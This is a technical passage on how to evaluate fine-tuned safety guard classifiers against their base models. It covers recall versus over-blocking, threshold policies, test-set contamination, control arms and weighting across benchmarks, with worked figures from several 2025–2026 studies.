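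### Llama Guard 3 and five fine-tuned versions

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) simulated a deployment of Llama Guard 3 in which disinformation attacks became more common. They then fine-tuned the guard with LoRA on 480 labelled items, using the same data for each of five training seeds. They compared the base guard with the five fine-tuned versions and reported both kinds of error.

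Their labels come from GPT-5-Nano, which applied a written policy and agreed with human labels on 93% of the items in the source dataset. Recall and the false-positive rate, which they call "over-block", both use these labels. Because GPT-5-Nano also labeled the training data, part of any gain could come from the guard learning GPT-5-Nano's mistakes.

To pass, a guard needed a recall of at least 76.05% and an over-block rate of at most 6.92%. These limits allowed recall to fall by 5 points, and the over-block rate to rise by 5 points, from their values at the start of the deployment. The test set had 2,820 items, of which 573 were unsafe.

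| System | Recall | Over-block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base guard | 76.4% | 4.7% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned guard, five seeds | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% | Four of five fail on over-block |
| Base guard with probe | 78.4% | 3.25% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned guard with probe, mean of five seeds | 79.2% | 3.25% | All five pass |

Every fine-tuned guard caught more unsafe items than the base guard and wrongly flagged more safe ones. All of them flagged an item when its "unsafe" probability, relative to "safe", reached 0.5. A higher threshold might have brought the four failing guards under the over-block limit while keeping recall above the floor, but these results don't show whether it would have.

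In the rows with a probe, a small classifier reads the guard's internal state and reverses verdicts it estimates to be wrong. With probes, both systems have the same over-block rate, and the fine-tuned guard's recall is 0.8 points higher, or about five of the 573 unsafe items. This suggests that much of the original gain came from flagging more readily. It is not a clean test, though, because Sandoval and Topcu trained a new probe for the fine-tuned guard, and a probe does more than move a threshold.

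Whether a guard passes can also change easily. The base guard cleared the recall floor by less than half a point, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from 72.8% to 79.7%. On a smaller set of 300 items, 47 of them unsafe, the results reversed, with the base guard failing on recall and four of the five fine-tuned guards passing. Each unsafe item in that set changes recall by 2.1 points.

Whether the overall effect is positive or negative depends on the metric. On a larger pool of 3,420 items, about 20% of them unsafe, mean recall rose from 76.3% to 82.5% and mean over-block rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. On average, the classifier caught roughly 43 more unsafe items per run and wrongly blocked roughly 77 more safe ones. Using these average rates, balanced accuracy rises by 1.7 points, while accuracy falls by 1.0 point and F1 by 0.6. With the same error rates on a benchmark with 50% unsafe items,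 F1 would rise by 2.6 points.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether 43 catches are worth 77 false alarms depends on what each error costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combines them into one risk:

R = (1 − π)f + πλ(1 − r)

λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, and π should reflect the traffic the guard will receive. In Hu's comparison of general-purpose models used as moderators, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest risk when both errors had equal weight and harmful content was common, but OLMo-2-7B had the lowest risk when at most 5% of the content was harmful. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless ones, and false alarms account for most of the risk when nearly all content is harmless.

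For a base and a fine-tuned guard, the formula gives a break-even cost. If recall and the false-positive rate both rise, fine-tuning lowers the risk only when

λ > ((1 − π)/π) × (rise in false-positive rate / rise in recall)

In Sandoval and Topcu's larger pool, a miss would have to be at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same error rates but 7% unsafe traffic, the break-even ratio would be about 6. An evaluator who can't agree on λ with the product's owners can report the break-even ratio and let them judge.

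Balanced accuracy also implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms. It ranks guards in the same order as R when λ = (1 − π)/π, which is about 13 if 7% of the traffic is unsafe. Using it for that traffic means treating one miss as being as bad as about 13 false alarms. That may be reasonable for instructions on building weapons, but it's hard to justify for mild profanity.

### Four threshold policies

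| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep each guard's native threshold | What happens if we swap the guards and change nothing else? |
| Tune each guard's threshold on validation data | How well does the recipe work when it includes setting the threshold? |
| Match the guards on a stated false-positive rate | Which guard catches more for the same rate of false alarms? |
| Use no threshold, only ROC-AUC or AUPRC | Which guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones more reliably? |

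**Native thresholds** suit a team that will deploy the guard as released. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (attempts to insert unauthorised instructions into a model's input), keeps released detectors at their own thresholds because that is how they would behave for a practitioner. The differences in the running example also use native thresholds, so some of the loss on D could come from a threshold shift.

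The better native setting can differ between benchmarks. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its strict and loose modes. Loose mode had the higher F1 on ToxicChat (81.3 against 63.8), but strict mode had the higher F1 on Aegis 2.0 (86.2 against 82.4).

**Tuning on validation data** means scoring a separate labelled set, choosing the threshold that gives the best metric value, and applying it unchanged to the test items. The base guard's threshold needs to be tuned the same way as the fine-tuned guard's. *PIDS-Bench* tunes thresholds for its own trained models but not for released detectors, so part of any performance gap between the two groups may come from the tuning.

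Maximising F1 can perversely lead a guard to flag everything when it can't tell safe items from unsafe ones. Guo and colleagues note that if scores are calibrated (30% of the items scored 0.3 are unsafe, and so on), the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best attainable F1. If the guard gives every item the score π, the share of items that are unsafe, its best F1 is 2π/(1 + π), so the best threshold is π/(1 + π). This is below π, so the guard flags every item.

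Something like this seems to have happened in *FlexGuard*. Ding and colleagues tuned the thresholds of several released guards for three definitions of "unsafe". Under the strictest definition, half of the items are unsafe, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 on both prompts and responses, and WildGuard scored 66.67 on responses. Under the moderate definition, 37.5% of items are unsafe, and WildGuard scored 54.55 on responses, which is also the F1 for flagging everything. The false-positive rate would have shown whether these guards were flagging everything, because it would then be 100%.

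A small validation set can make the fitted threshold unreliable. Guo and colleagues raised their detector's median F1 from 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.793 by fitting the threshold on ten labelled items per benchmark. But on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the same procedure lowered F1 by 0.025. Few products can reproduce the results of fitting a threshold for each benchmark, because users' prompts aren't labelled with the benchmark they resemble. A single threshold for all benchmarks is usually closer to how a classifier is deployed.

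**Matching the false-positive rate** is the most direct check for a threshold shift. The evaluator picks a rate, such as 1%, and uses safe validation items to find the threshold that produces it for the base guard and for each fine-tuned guard. The evaluator then compares recall at those thresholds. In the bell-curve example, the fine-tuned guard's threshold would move up by 0.5 and the apparent gain would disappear.

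The measured gap between two classifiers can depend on the false-positive rate at which they are compared. In one test from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), two configurations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had recalls of 8.9% and 29.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. At 3%, they had recalls of 45.9% and 51.3%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 5. Comparing classifiers at a low false-positive rate also requires many harmless prompts. Benchmark D has 200, so a 1% rate would correspond to only two false positives.

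Some guards can't be matched at a low false-positive rate. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If a guard gives every flagged item the same score and wrongly flags 10% of safe items, it can reach 1% only by discarding nine in ten flags at random, which also removes nine in ten of its correct flags.

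**Ranking metrics** don't depend on a threshold. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change ROC-AUC, so a gain in it is evidence of better discrimination. But ROC-AUC covers all false-positive rates, including those too high for any product, and a guard that ranks examples well can still perform badly at its native threshold.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides every score's log-odds by the same constant. This preserves the ranking and moves no score across 0.5, so it can't fix over-refusal at that threshold. Hu used it to cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing a single verdict. Calibration does matter if the operator sets the threshold according to how serious each type of error is, because the rule is then to flag when the calibrated probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.09 for λ = 10.

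### When to refit the threshold

If the recipe includes tuning the threshold, it should be tuned separately for each training seed, because guards trained with different seeds can produce scores on very different scales. In *PIDS-Bench*, one model's tuned thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over five seeds. Applying the threshold from seed 1 to all five guards would produce errors that don't occur when the recipe is followed, distorting both the mean difference and the spread across seeds.

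The bootstrap should also account for the threshold's dependence on which validation items the team collected. In each repetition, the evaluator should redraw the validation items, refit every threshold, redraw the test items and recalculate the difference. Leaving the thresholds fixed treats them as known in advance and usually makes the interval too narrow. Thresholds set to match a false-positive rate need refitting too, because a threshold that gives 1% on one sample of safe items will give a different rate on another.

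If a released checkpoint comes with a threshold, however, that threshold stays fixed in every repetition because it is part of the product, like the weights.

### Guards without scores and benchmarks with one label

A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has one recall, r, and one false-positive rate, f. These give a single point on the ROC plot, and the guard has no threshold to vary to trace the rest of the curve. Some software still reports an "AUC" by drawing straight lines from that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + r − f)/2, which is the balanced accuracy.

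Evaluators with access to the model's outputs can often recover a score. Ding and colleagues take the model's raw values (logits) z for the two answer tokens and calculate

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

This isn't possible when the provider hides the token probabilities, as Hu found with GPT-5.4-mini. If only the base guard lacks scores, the evaluator can still set the fine-tuned guard's threshold to match the base guard's false-positive rate and compare recall at that rate. If neither guard has scores, the evaluator can report only the two error rates at the native setting.

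Many jailbreak collections contain only unsafe items, and some over-refusal tests contain only safe ones. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC need both kinds, so they cannot be computed on these benchmarks. HiveTrace's guard leaderboard reports only recall and the miss rate on the unsafe sets, and only the false-positive rate and its complement on the safe sets. On an all-unsafe set, F1 equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is recall, so it gives no information beyond recall, and a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score.

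An evaluator can pair an all-unsafe set with an all-safe one and calculate balanced accuracy. The result may be misleading if the sets differ in topic or style. For example, if the unsafe set consists of long role-play jailbreaks and the safe set of short everyday questions, a guard could score well by flagging long prompts. Benchmark D avoids this problem because its harmless prompts have harmful counterparts.

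### Reporting F1 and the two error rates

The best argument for F1 is that published tables use it. Na, for instance, took the scores of four rival guards from an earlier paper's release and could compare new scores with them only by computing F1 on the harmful class with the same weighting. If a study leaves out F1, readers have to rerun the guards to make such a comparison. F1 also reflects precision at the benchmark's own share of unsafe items, which is useful when that share is close to the share in the product's traffic.

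F1 is not enough on its own, though, because recall and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from it. Those two rates, together with the numbers of safe and unsafe items, are enough to calculate F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy, as well as precision and risk for any other traffic. Accuracy has the same limitation as F1. On Hu's balanced items, Gemma-2-9B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B had similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 81.5%, but Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrongly flagged 17% and missed 21%.

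In the running example, the mean of −4.0 on benchmark D also doesn't show which errors changed. The fine-tuned model could be wrongly flagging 16 more harmless prompts per run with recall unchanged, missing 16 more harmful prompts, or wrongly flagging 24 more harmless prompts while catching 8 more harmful ones. Raising the threshold might recover the loss in the first and third cases, but in the second it would make the model miss even more harmful prompts.

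## Choosing the benchmarks and keeping the two models comparable

A confidence interval around a per-benchmark difference doesn't show whether the benchmarks suit the question, or whether the evaluator ran the two guards under comparable conditions. For example, if the tuning data contain some test items, those items inflate the gain in nearly every bootstrap sample, and the interval can be narrow around the wrong value. The evaluator has to prevent such faults in the design or look for them separately.

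### Building a fixed panel

A fixed panel is a named set of benchmarks, and the study's conclusions apply only to that set. The evaluator should choose the panel before the runs, because a benchmark added afterwards may have been chosen for its result. Each benchmark should detect a kind of gain or loss that the others could miss.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their benchmark panel and the one in the running example each fill four of the five usual roles.

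| Role | Running example | Alderete and colleagues | Source of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning domain | A | Aegis 2.0 test split, 1,709 prompts | Human annotators |
| Other harms | B | None | |
| Jailbreaks | C | WildJailbreak, 15,000 synthetic prompts | The dataset's harmful and benign categories |
| Harmless look-alikes | D | OR-Bench, 15,000 harmless and 655 toxic prompts | The way each set was built |
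| Real traffic | None | ToxicChat, 10,165 user prompts | Toxicity labels, about 56% from humans |

The roles matter because a guard can do well in one and badly in another, so a panel limited to the tuning domain can be misleading. On Aegis 2.0, which is in that domain, all eight trained configurations beat Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict, with balanced accuracies of 78.0% to 84.6% against 76.8%. On WildJailbreak, all eight did worse than Ministral, scoring 54.5% to 69.6% against 77.7%. They also flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, while Ministral flagged under 3%.

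Harmless prompts that look harmful should be paired with harmful ones, because testing on the harmless prompts alone can make fine-tuning look as if it only made the model worse. One of the untrained 400-million-parameter models flagged only 1.5% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, the lowest rate in the study, but it also flagged only 1.2% of the toxic ones. After full fine-tuning (training all the weights), it flagged 27.1% of the harmless prompts and 92.7% of the toxic ones.

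The number of prompts in a benchmark also matters. Alderete and colleagues chose OR-Bench over XSTest because XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to separate models a few points apart. Benchmark D, with 200 harmless prompts, has the same weakness. If a guard wrongly flags 10% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about ±4 points.

The next step is to write one policy and map every benchmark's labels to it. The mapping should assign each category in each benchmark to one of three groups: unsafe, safe or excluded from the panel. For instance, a request for erotic fiction may be labeled toxic in one dataset but be acceptable under the product's policy.

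Dataset versions also need to be frozen. ToxicChat, for example, has releases labelled 1123 and 0124. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a software library for guards, records such details with each published score. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. The library doesn't show scores side by side if they differ in any of these, and it shows a missing score as a dash, not as zero.

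The plan should also specify exclusions, which shouldn't depend on either guard's verdicts. Alderete and colleagues dropped redacted and empty prompts. Their rule for rejecting any training run with more than 1% of outputs at the length limit removed one seed from each of two configurations. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied how prompts and settings change a fixed model's score. They left out 371 test rows that earlier work had already used, then restored them in a second analysis to see whether the results changed.

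Both teams fixed their plans before the main runs and recorded a hash of the plan file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Plans still need corrections after that, and Alderete and colleagues list 26, with the effect of each on the results.

### Test items in the tuning data

If a test item is also in the tuning data, the fine-tuned guard may repeat the label it learned instead of classifying the prompt by its content. The base guard was not tuned on that data, so the measured gain is usually too high.

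Alderete and colleagues checked the released Aegis 2.0 files before training. Of the 1,964 items in the test split, 219 shared a prompt with the training split, and 34 of those had a different label there. They removed all 219 and another 36 redacted items, leaving 1,709. Anyone who trains and tests on the files as released will test partly on prompts from the training split.

The conflicting labels make the bias harder to predict. A guard that had memorised every training label would be right on 185 of the 219 items, or 84%. Memorising would look like a gain of 14 points if the base guard scored 70% on these items, but like a loss if it scored 90%.

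A team can create the same problem by splitting its own data at random, because copies of a repeated prompt can land in both the training and test sets. Suppose this happened to 11% of the items in A, with the same mix of safe and unsafe items as the rest, and the fine-tuned guard gained 20 points on them. The gain on the other items would be (6.0 − 0.11 × 20) / 0.89, or about 4.3 points instead of 6.0. The standard error of 0.7 would not reflect this difference.

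Exact copies are easy to find. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers to maths problems, compared item identifiers and standardised text. Such matching misses paraphrases and jailbreaks that put a new request into a familiar template. To avoid a similar problem, Xu and Chen grouped items that shared text, named entities or rare phrases and kept each group on one side of the split. A team with jailbreak data could group items by template.

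### Items the base guard has already seen

The base guard's training data may include the test items, since many safety benchmarks have been public for years. If so, its score is too high. The fine-tuned guard starts from the same weights and inherits the advantage, but tuning on other data can weaken it, so the measured gain is usually too low. In the running example, part of the −2.5 on C could come from the guard forgetting test items rather than getting worse at detecting jailbreaks.

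A guard's model card may list its training data. The sample entry in *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives a guard an F1 of 0.91 and marks the result as contaminated because the guard's maker trained on the dataset used to score it. This mark is not one of the settings that must match, so two scores can have identical settings even though only one is contaminated.

When the training data are secret, the best check is to compare the difference between the two models on older items with their difference on items written after the base guard's training data were collected. Xu and colleagues reported problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, separately because their model's training data ended in March 2025. New items are often scarce, though. Among these problems, the base model rarely or never solved just ten. One training method improved results on six of the ten and another on two,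 a gap too small to be conclusive (p = 0.17).

### Prompt templates and length limits

A guard that writes its verdict as text can be sensitive to the prompt template, meaning the instructions around the item it classifies. If the evaluator gives both guards a template that only the fine-tuned one was trained on, the base guard may do worse for reasons unrelated to safety, and the measured gain from fine-tuning will be too high. If both get the base guard's template but fine-tuning used a different one, the measured gain may be too low. For a deployment decision, each guard should usually get the template it would have in the product. Running both guards with both templates shows how much the difference between them depends on the template.

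Some changes to prompt format hardly affect the difference between two models, but others can reverse it. In one comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA, Alderete and colleagues tested eight versions of each prompt with different spacing and quotation marks, and the difference stayed between 2.03 and 2.21 points. For another pair of models, putting the prompts in capitals turned a 2.77-point lead for full fine-tuning into a 2.88-point deficit.

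Truncation puts the guard with the shorter input limit at a disadvantage. In the same study, models that wrote a verdict read the first 128 tokens of a prompt, while those with a classification head read 256. Of the harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, 81.3% were longer than 128 tokens and 18.9% were longer than 256. The usual check is to rescore only the items that fit both limits. On Aegis 2.0, this kept 1,509 of the 1,709 items and changed the comparisons between output formats by less than 0.4 points. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, it would keep only the shortest 18.7%.

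Giving both models the same token limit can also make the comparison unfair. Xu and Chen gave several models 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. A version of Qwen3-1.7B tuned on the biology of ageing gave a readable answer to 94% of the questions. In a separate run, the untuned version hit the limit on 97.4% of the questions and scored 2.5%, although it scored 39.2% with reasoning switched off. An evaluator comparing the two at this limit could mistake shorter answers for greater knowledge.

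Fine-tuning can also make answers longer. In *Phantom Gains*, a model trained on a larger model's answers picked up its wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 55.0% to 54.6%, but accuracy on finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That rise probably overstates the improvement, because answers to easier problems are more likely to be finished. Guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict carry the same risk. Evaluators should report the share of cut-off outputs for both guards and raise the limit until that share is small, unless the product has a fixed limit.

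### Faults in the software

Some faults affect only the fine-tuned guard and tend to hide a gain. LoRA software finds the layers to adapt by name, and Alderete and colleagues warn that their LoRA software reports an error only if no name matches, so a run could adapt only some of the intended layers and still finish normally. Xu and Chen describe serving software that replaced a tuned model's own output layer with a different one. Logging the adapted layers guards against the first fault, and comparing a few outputs from the training and serving software can reveal the second.

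Another useful check is to run the base guard twice, once in its own setup and once in the fine-tuned guard's. Any consistent difference between the runs must come from the setup. The results may not match exactly, even at temperature 0. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, 8% of its results changed, mostly because the server processed many requests together. Sending the requests one at a time cut this to 2%.

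Repeating an evaluation on new items can't detect a fault that affects every run. In the project that Xu and Chen audited, the software sent the model the correct answer along with each question. A repeat on new items confirmed the reported gain because it had the same fault. Reading the inputs, counting their tokens and comparing the scores with trivial baselines exposed the fault. Xu and Chen then introduced faults into a working setup, and in 9 of 20 cases a repeat on new items reproduced the false result at a similar size.

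### Labels that follow the tuning policy

Two guards trained on different policies will disagree on some items even if both work as intended. If the benchmark's labels follow the tuning policy, the fine-tuned guard will be scored as correct on most of those items. The gain then accurately measures agreement with the new policy but overstates the improvement in recognising harm. This applies to any held-out split of the tuning data, so part of the +6.0 on A may come from the change of policy. A benchmark labelled under the base guard's policy biases the comparison in favour of the base guard.

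As a check, annotators can relabel a sample under each written policy without seeing the guards' verdicts. The evaluator then reports the difference between the guards separately for items that get the same label under both policies. If the gain disappears on those items, the fine-tuned guard has learned the new policy but has probably not become better at recognising the harms that both policies cover.

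A collection of 15,140 forum prompts shows how much the definition can matter. Its labels mark whether a prompt is a jailbreak template, which may contain no harmful request. Alderete and colleagues therefore used it only to test ranking, not accuracy. Their trained classifiers ranked prompts less reliably than Ministral on the three outside benchmarks with safety labels, but as well or better on the forum prompts. The different definition could explain this, but so could contamination, because about a third of the forum prompts are also in the Aegis 2.0 training split.

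### Seeds scored on different items

If the evaluator scores each seed on a different set of items, a difference between the sets can look like a difference between seeds. This error can make a seed look better or worse than the others, depending on which seed gets the easier items.

Xu and colleagues ran into this when they trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, keeping only those that agreed with the majority of its attempts. They counted the problems it lost for each one it gained, so a ratio above 1 means that training did more harm than good. They had scored seed 0 on 1,163 problems, but seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of them. Seed 0 looked much better, possibly because of the larger set, so they used stored outputs to recalculate its result on the same 175 problems.

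| Seed | Ratio as first scored | Gained on the same 175 | Lost on the same 175 | Ratio on the same 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

The gap remained, so the choice of problems doesn't explain it. The counts are small, though, so the ratios are rough. The team could make the correction only because it had stored results for each problem, which is a good reason to save every guard's verdict on every item.

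### What the difference can be attributed to

Even without any of these faults, δ_b measures the effect of the whole recipe. The fine-tuned guard differs from the base guard in its training data, learning rate, number of updates and sometimes its output format, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. δ_b also includes the effects of accidental features of the data. For example, the Aegis 2.0 training files include 5,000 refusal examples that repeat unsafe prompts from the main file, which raises the unsafe share of the usable training data from 50.7% to 59.1%. Alderete and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to their models' over-refusal.

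Xu and Chen used the same items, settings and schedule to compare the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. They declared the comparison descriptive and set a limit on its interpretation before the runs. A single tuned checkpoint can't show whether training on only part of the data would have had the same effect.

### Control arms

To find out whether one ingredient matters, the evaluator needs a control arm, which is a second set of fine-tuned guards that differ only in that ingredient. Suppose the team wants to know whether some new jailbreak examples help. It could replace them with the same number of ordinary examples and train again from the same base guard. If g_s is the control guard with seed s, the effect of the new examples on benchmark b is

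E_s[M_b(f_s)] − E_s[M_b(g_s)]

The base guard's score isn't in this formula, so running the base guard with the wrong template, for example, can't distort it.

Alderete and colleagues found that training a LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%, even though the reason comes too late to affect the verdict. The longer training text alone might explain the gain. To test this, they used control arms in which they replaced the reasons in the training data.

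| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
| A reason written for another prompt | 80.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't help, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Reasons from other prompts produced about half of the gain, so only part of it depended on the reason fitting the prompt.

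A control arm also needs as much tuning as the arm it is compared with. The model without reasons used a learning rate taken from earlier work, and halving that rate raised its score by 1.67 points, which cuts the apparent benefit of the reasons from 4.0 points to 2.3. The team didn't retrain the other model at the lower rate, so the benefit under equal tuning is unknown.

Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each arm, with the same number of seeds and the same validation data. When Alderete and colleagues did this for LoRA and full fine-tuning in one of their models, with six learning rates and five seeds per rate, LoRA's deficit of about 2 points disappeared. In an earlier search, they had scored the learning rates on the test items. The improvements of 1.0 to 1.3 points were hardly larger than the 1.03 points that picking the best of five rates on those items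 could produce by chance, so they moved the search to validation data.

Differences in the amount of training data can mislead in the same way. In the first comparison in *Phantom Gains*, one model trained on its own majority answers, with about 50 examples per round, while the other trained on a larger model's answers, with about 247 examples. Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison, drawing problems from the same source and giving each model about 250 examples. Over three seeds, training on the larger model's answers raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while training on majority answers changed it by −1.5 to +3.3 points, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gap.

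## Combining effects across benchmarks

The per-benchmark differences in the running example range from +6.0 on A to −4.0 on D. Most studies would also report an average, called the pooled effect:

Δ = Σ_b w_b δ_b

Here w_b is the weight of benchmark b, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are part of the estimand. An evaluator who chose them after seeing the scores in the example could report a gain, a loss or no change.

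### What each set of weights estimates

| Weights | A, B, C, D (%) | Pooled effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.0 | What is the average change across the benchmarks in this panel? |
| Equal, without A | 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | −2.0 | What is the average change outside the tuning domain? |
| Number of items | 45.5, 22.7, 22.7, 9.1 | +1.9 | What is the average change if each benchmark counts in proportion to its size? |
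| Inverse variance | 46.5, 22.8, 22.8, 7.9 | +2.0 | If the effect were the same on every benchmark, what would it be? |
| Expected traffic, for one imagined product | 60, 30, 2, 8 | +3.4 | What is the average change if each benchmark counts in proportion to the traffic it resembles? |

Each of these answers is correct, but they address different questions. A company that will use the guard only on data like A's has little reason to care about the −2.0, while a researcher who claims that the recipe improves guards in general has to account for it.

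Equal weights stop a large benchmark from dominating the average, but the average still depends on how the evaluator divides the data into benchmarks. If the team split A into two benchmarks, each with a difference of +6.0, the average would rise from 0.0 to +1.2.

Item weights give larger benchmarks more influence, though a benchmark's size may have nothing to do with its importance. In the running example they favour the tuning domain, but they can also favour benchmarks outside it. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, fine-tuned Laya-322M, a small general-purpose decision model, to screen Chinese questions about law and compliance. On 607 test items from that domain, accuracy rose from 76.61% to 98.85%. On 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a broader Chinese safety test, accuracy fell from 60.33% to 56.81%. The pooled gain is 9.4 percentage points with equal weights and 2.3 with item weights.

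Inverse-variance weights are proportional to 1/v_b, where v_b is the squared standard error of the difference on benchmark b. If the true effect is the same on every benchmark and the errors are independent, these weights give the most precise estimate of it. In the running example they nearly match the item weights, because larger benchmarks have smaller standard errors. If we add the variation between training seeds to v_b, the pooled effect rises to +2.6, because the effect varied most between seeds on C and D, the benchmarks where the recipe does harm, and they now get less weight.

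Inverse-variance weights also differ between guards. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports the standard deviation of F1 across repeated evaluations with different seeds. For the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard, it was 0.22 points on BeaverTails and 1.33 on XSTest, so BeaverTails would get about 37 times the weight of XSTest. The WildGuard test would get 38% of the total weight for that model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The weights would be unrelated to the importance of each benchmark, and they would also be unstable because some of these standard deviations come from only two or three runs.

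Traffic weights suit a deployment decision, but applying them to balanced accuracy doesn't give the balanced accuracy on the product's mixed traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate come from different items, so the evaluator should pool them separately:

r = Σ_b u_b r_b and f = Σ_b s_b f_b

u_b is the share of the product's unsafe traffic that resembles benchmark b, and s_b is the same share for safe traffic. Jailbreaks might be 2% of all traffic but 30% of the unsafe traffic, in which case recall on C should have a weight of 30%. Traffic that resembles none of the benchmarks gets no weight at all, however common it is.

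### Averages that hide disagreement

A pooled effect of zero can mean that nothing changed or that gains on some benchmarks cancelled out losses on others. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues more generally that evaluating models only by mean performance gives the same score to models with different profiles.

UniGuard's F1 is on average 0.35 lower than that of its Qwen3Guard base over eight standard tests, and this average represents the individual changes fairly well. The changes that Pham and colleagues report range from −1.01 on Aegis 2.0 prompts to +0.32 on WildGuard prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Aegis and WildGuard each supply two of the eight tests, but giving each dataset equal weight changes the average only to −0.34. However, the tests are not fully independent of the tuning data, because Pham and colleagues drew their 1,000 training cases from four of the six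 datasets that supply the tests.

F1 rose by 56.57 points on ATBench, 60.52 on PolicyGuardBench and 18.26 on DynaBench, the three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats. Including them raises the average change to about 12 points, which is not typical of either these three or the other benchmarks.

Chen's overall drop in accuracy on SafetyBench-ZH also combines gains in some categories with losses in others. The test has seven categories of 300 questions each. Accuracy rose by 6 points on illegal activities and 4 on mental health, and fell by nearly 9 on offensiveness. The overall drop implies an average fall of 6.5 points over the other four categories. Chen suggests that training on formal compliance questions made the guard worse at recognising colloquial abuse.

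Overall accuracy also needs care because 1,406 of the 2,100 questions are safe. A guard that flagged nothing would score 67%, higher than Laya before or after tuning. From Chen's error counts, Laya's balanced accuracy was 52.6% before tuning and 48.5% after, while guessing would give 50%. The base guard was barely better than guessing on this test, so tuning could not have reduced its ability much.

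Chen describes the same trade-off for a second model, CLM-8B, but its SafetyBench accuracy rose from 36.38% to 55.10% after tuning on the compliance data. Most of this apparent gain came from flagging fewer questions. The untuned model flagged 93% of the safe questions. After tuning, it raised 732 fewer false alarms but missed 339 more unsafe questions, so balanced accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 53.0%.

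Chen then added 458 replay items, which are examples of other tasks mixed into training to preserve a model's existing abilities. This raised Laya's accuracy on SafetyBench to 65.05%, while its accuracy in the tuning domain was 99.67%. Chen checked that none of the replay items were in the test, which suggests that both came from the same corpus. If so, SafetyBench had become part of the tuning domain and no longer measured how the recipe affects accuracy on unfamiliar harms.

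Two benchmarks that appear to measure the same thing can show changes in opposite directions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models rather than guards, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge their answers to unsafe prompts. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems. By the end of training, its rate of harmful answers, averaged over four LoRA settings, was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent.

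Both test sets contain only unsafe prompts, so the mix of safe and unsafe items can't explain the reversal. The prompts may differ in topic or style, or Llama Guard 3 may make different errors on the two sets. A study with only one of these benchmarks would have reached the opposite conclusion from a study with only the other. Of the 1,840 prompts in the full panel, 1,200 come from two BeaverTails subsets, so weighting benchmarks by their number of prompts would make the combined effect depend mostly on BeaverTails.

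### A fixed panel or a sample of benchmarks

Disagreement between benchmarks adds to the uncertainty only if the claim extends beyond the benchmarks tested. If the claim is about the average over A, B, C and D, anyone repeating the study would use the same four. The gap between +6.0 on A and −4.0 on D then shows that the recipe's effect differs between benchmarks, but it doesn't increase the standard error of the average. The interval for the pooled effect accounts only for variation across items and training seeds, and is much narrower than an interval for the effect on unseen benchmarks.

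Liu and colleagues analysed RealGuard this way, averaging F1 over three tasks within each training run. At 3 billion parameters, the 95% interval for the gain over the base guard was 1.28 to 2.25 points. This interval accounts for variation between training runs, but not for variation from the choice of tasks or test items.

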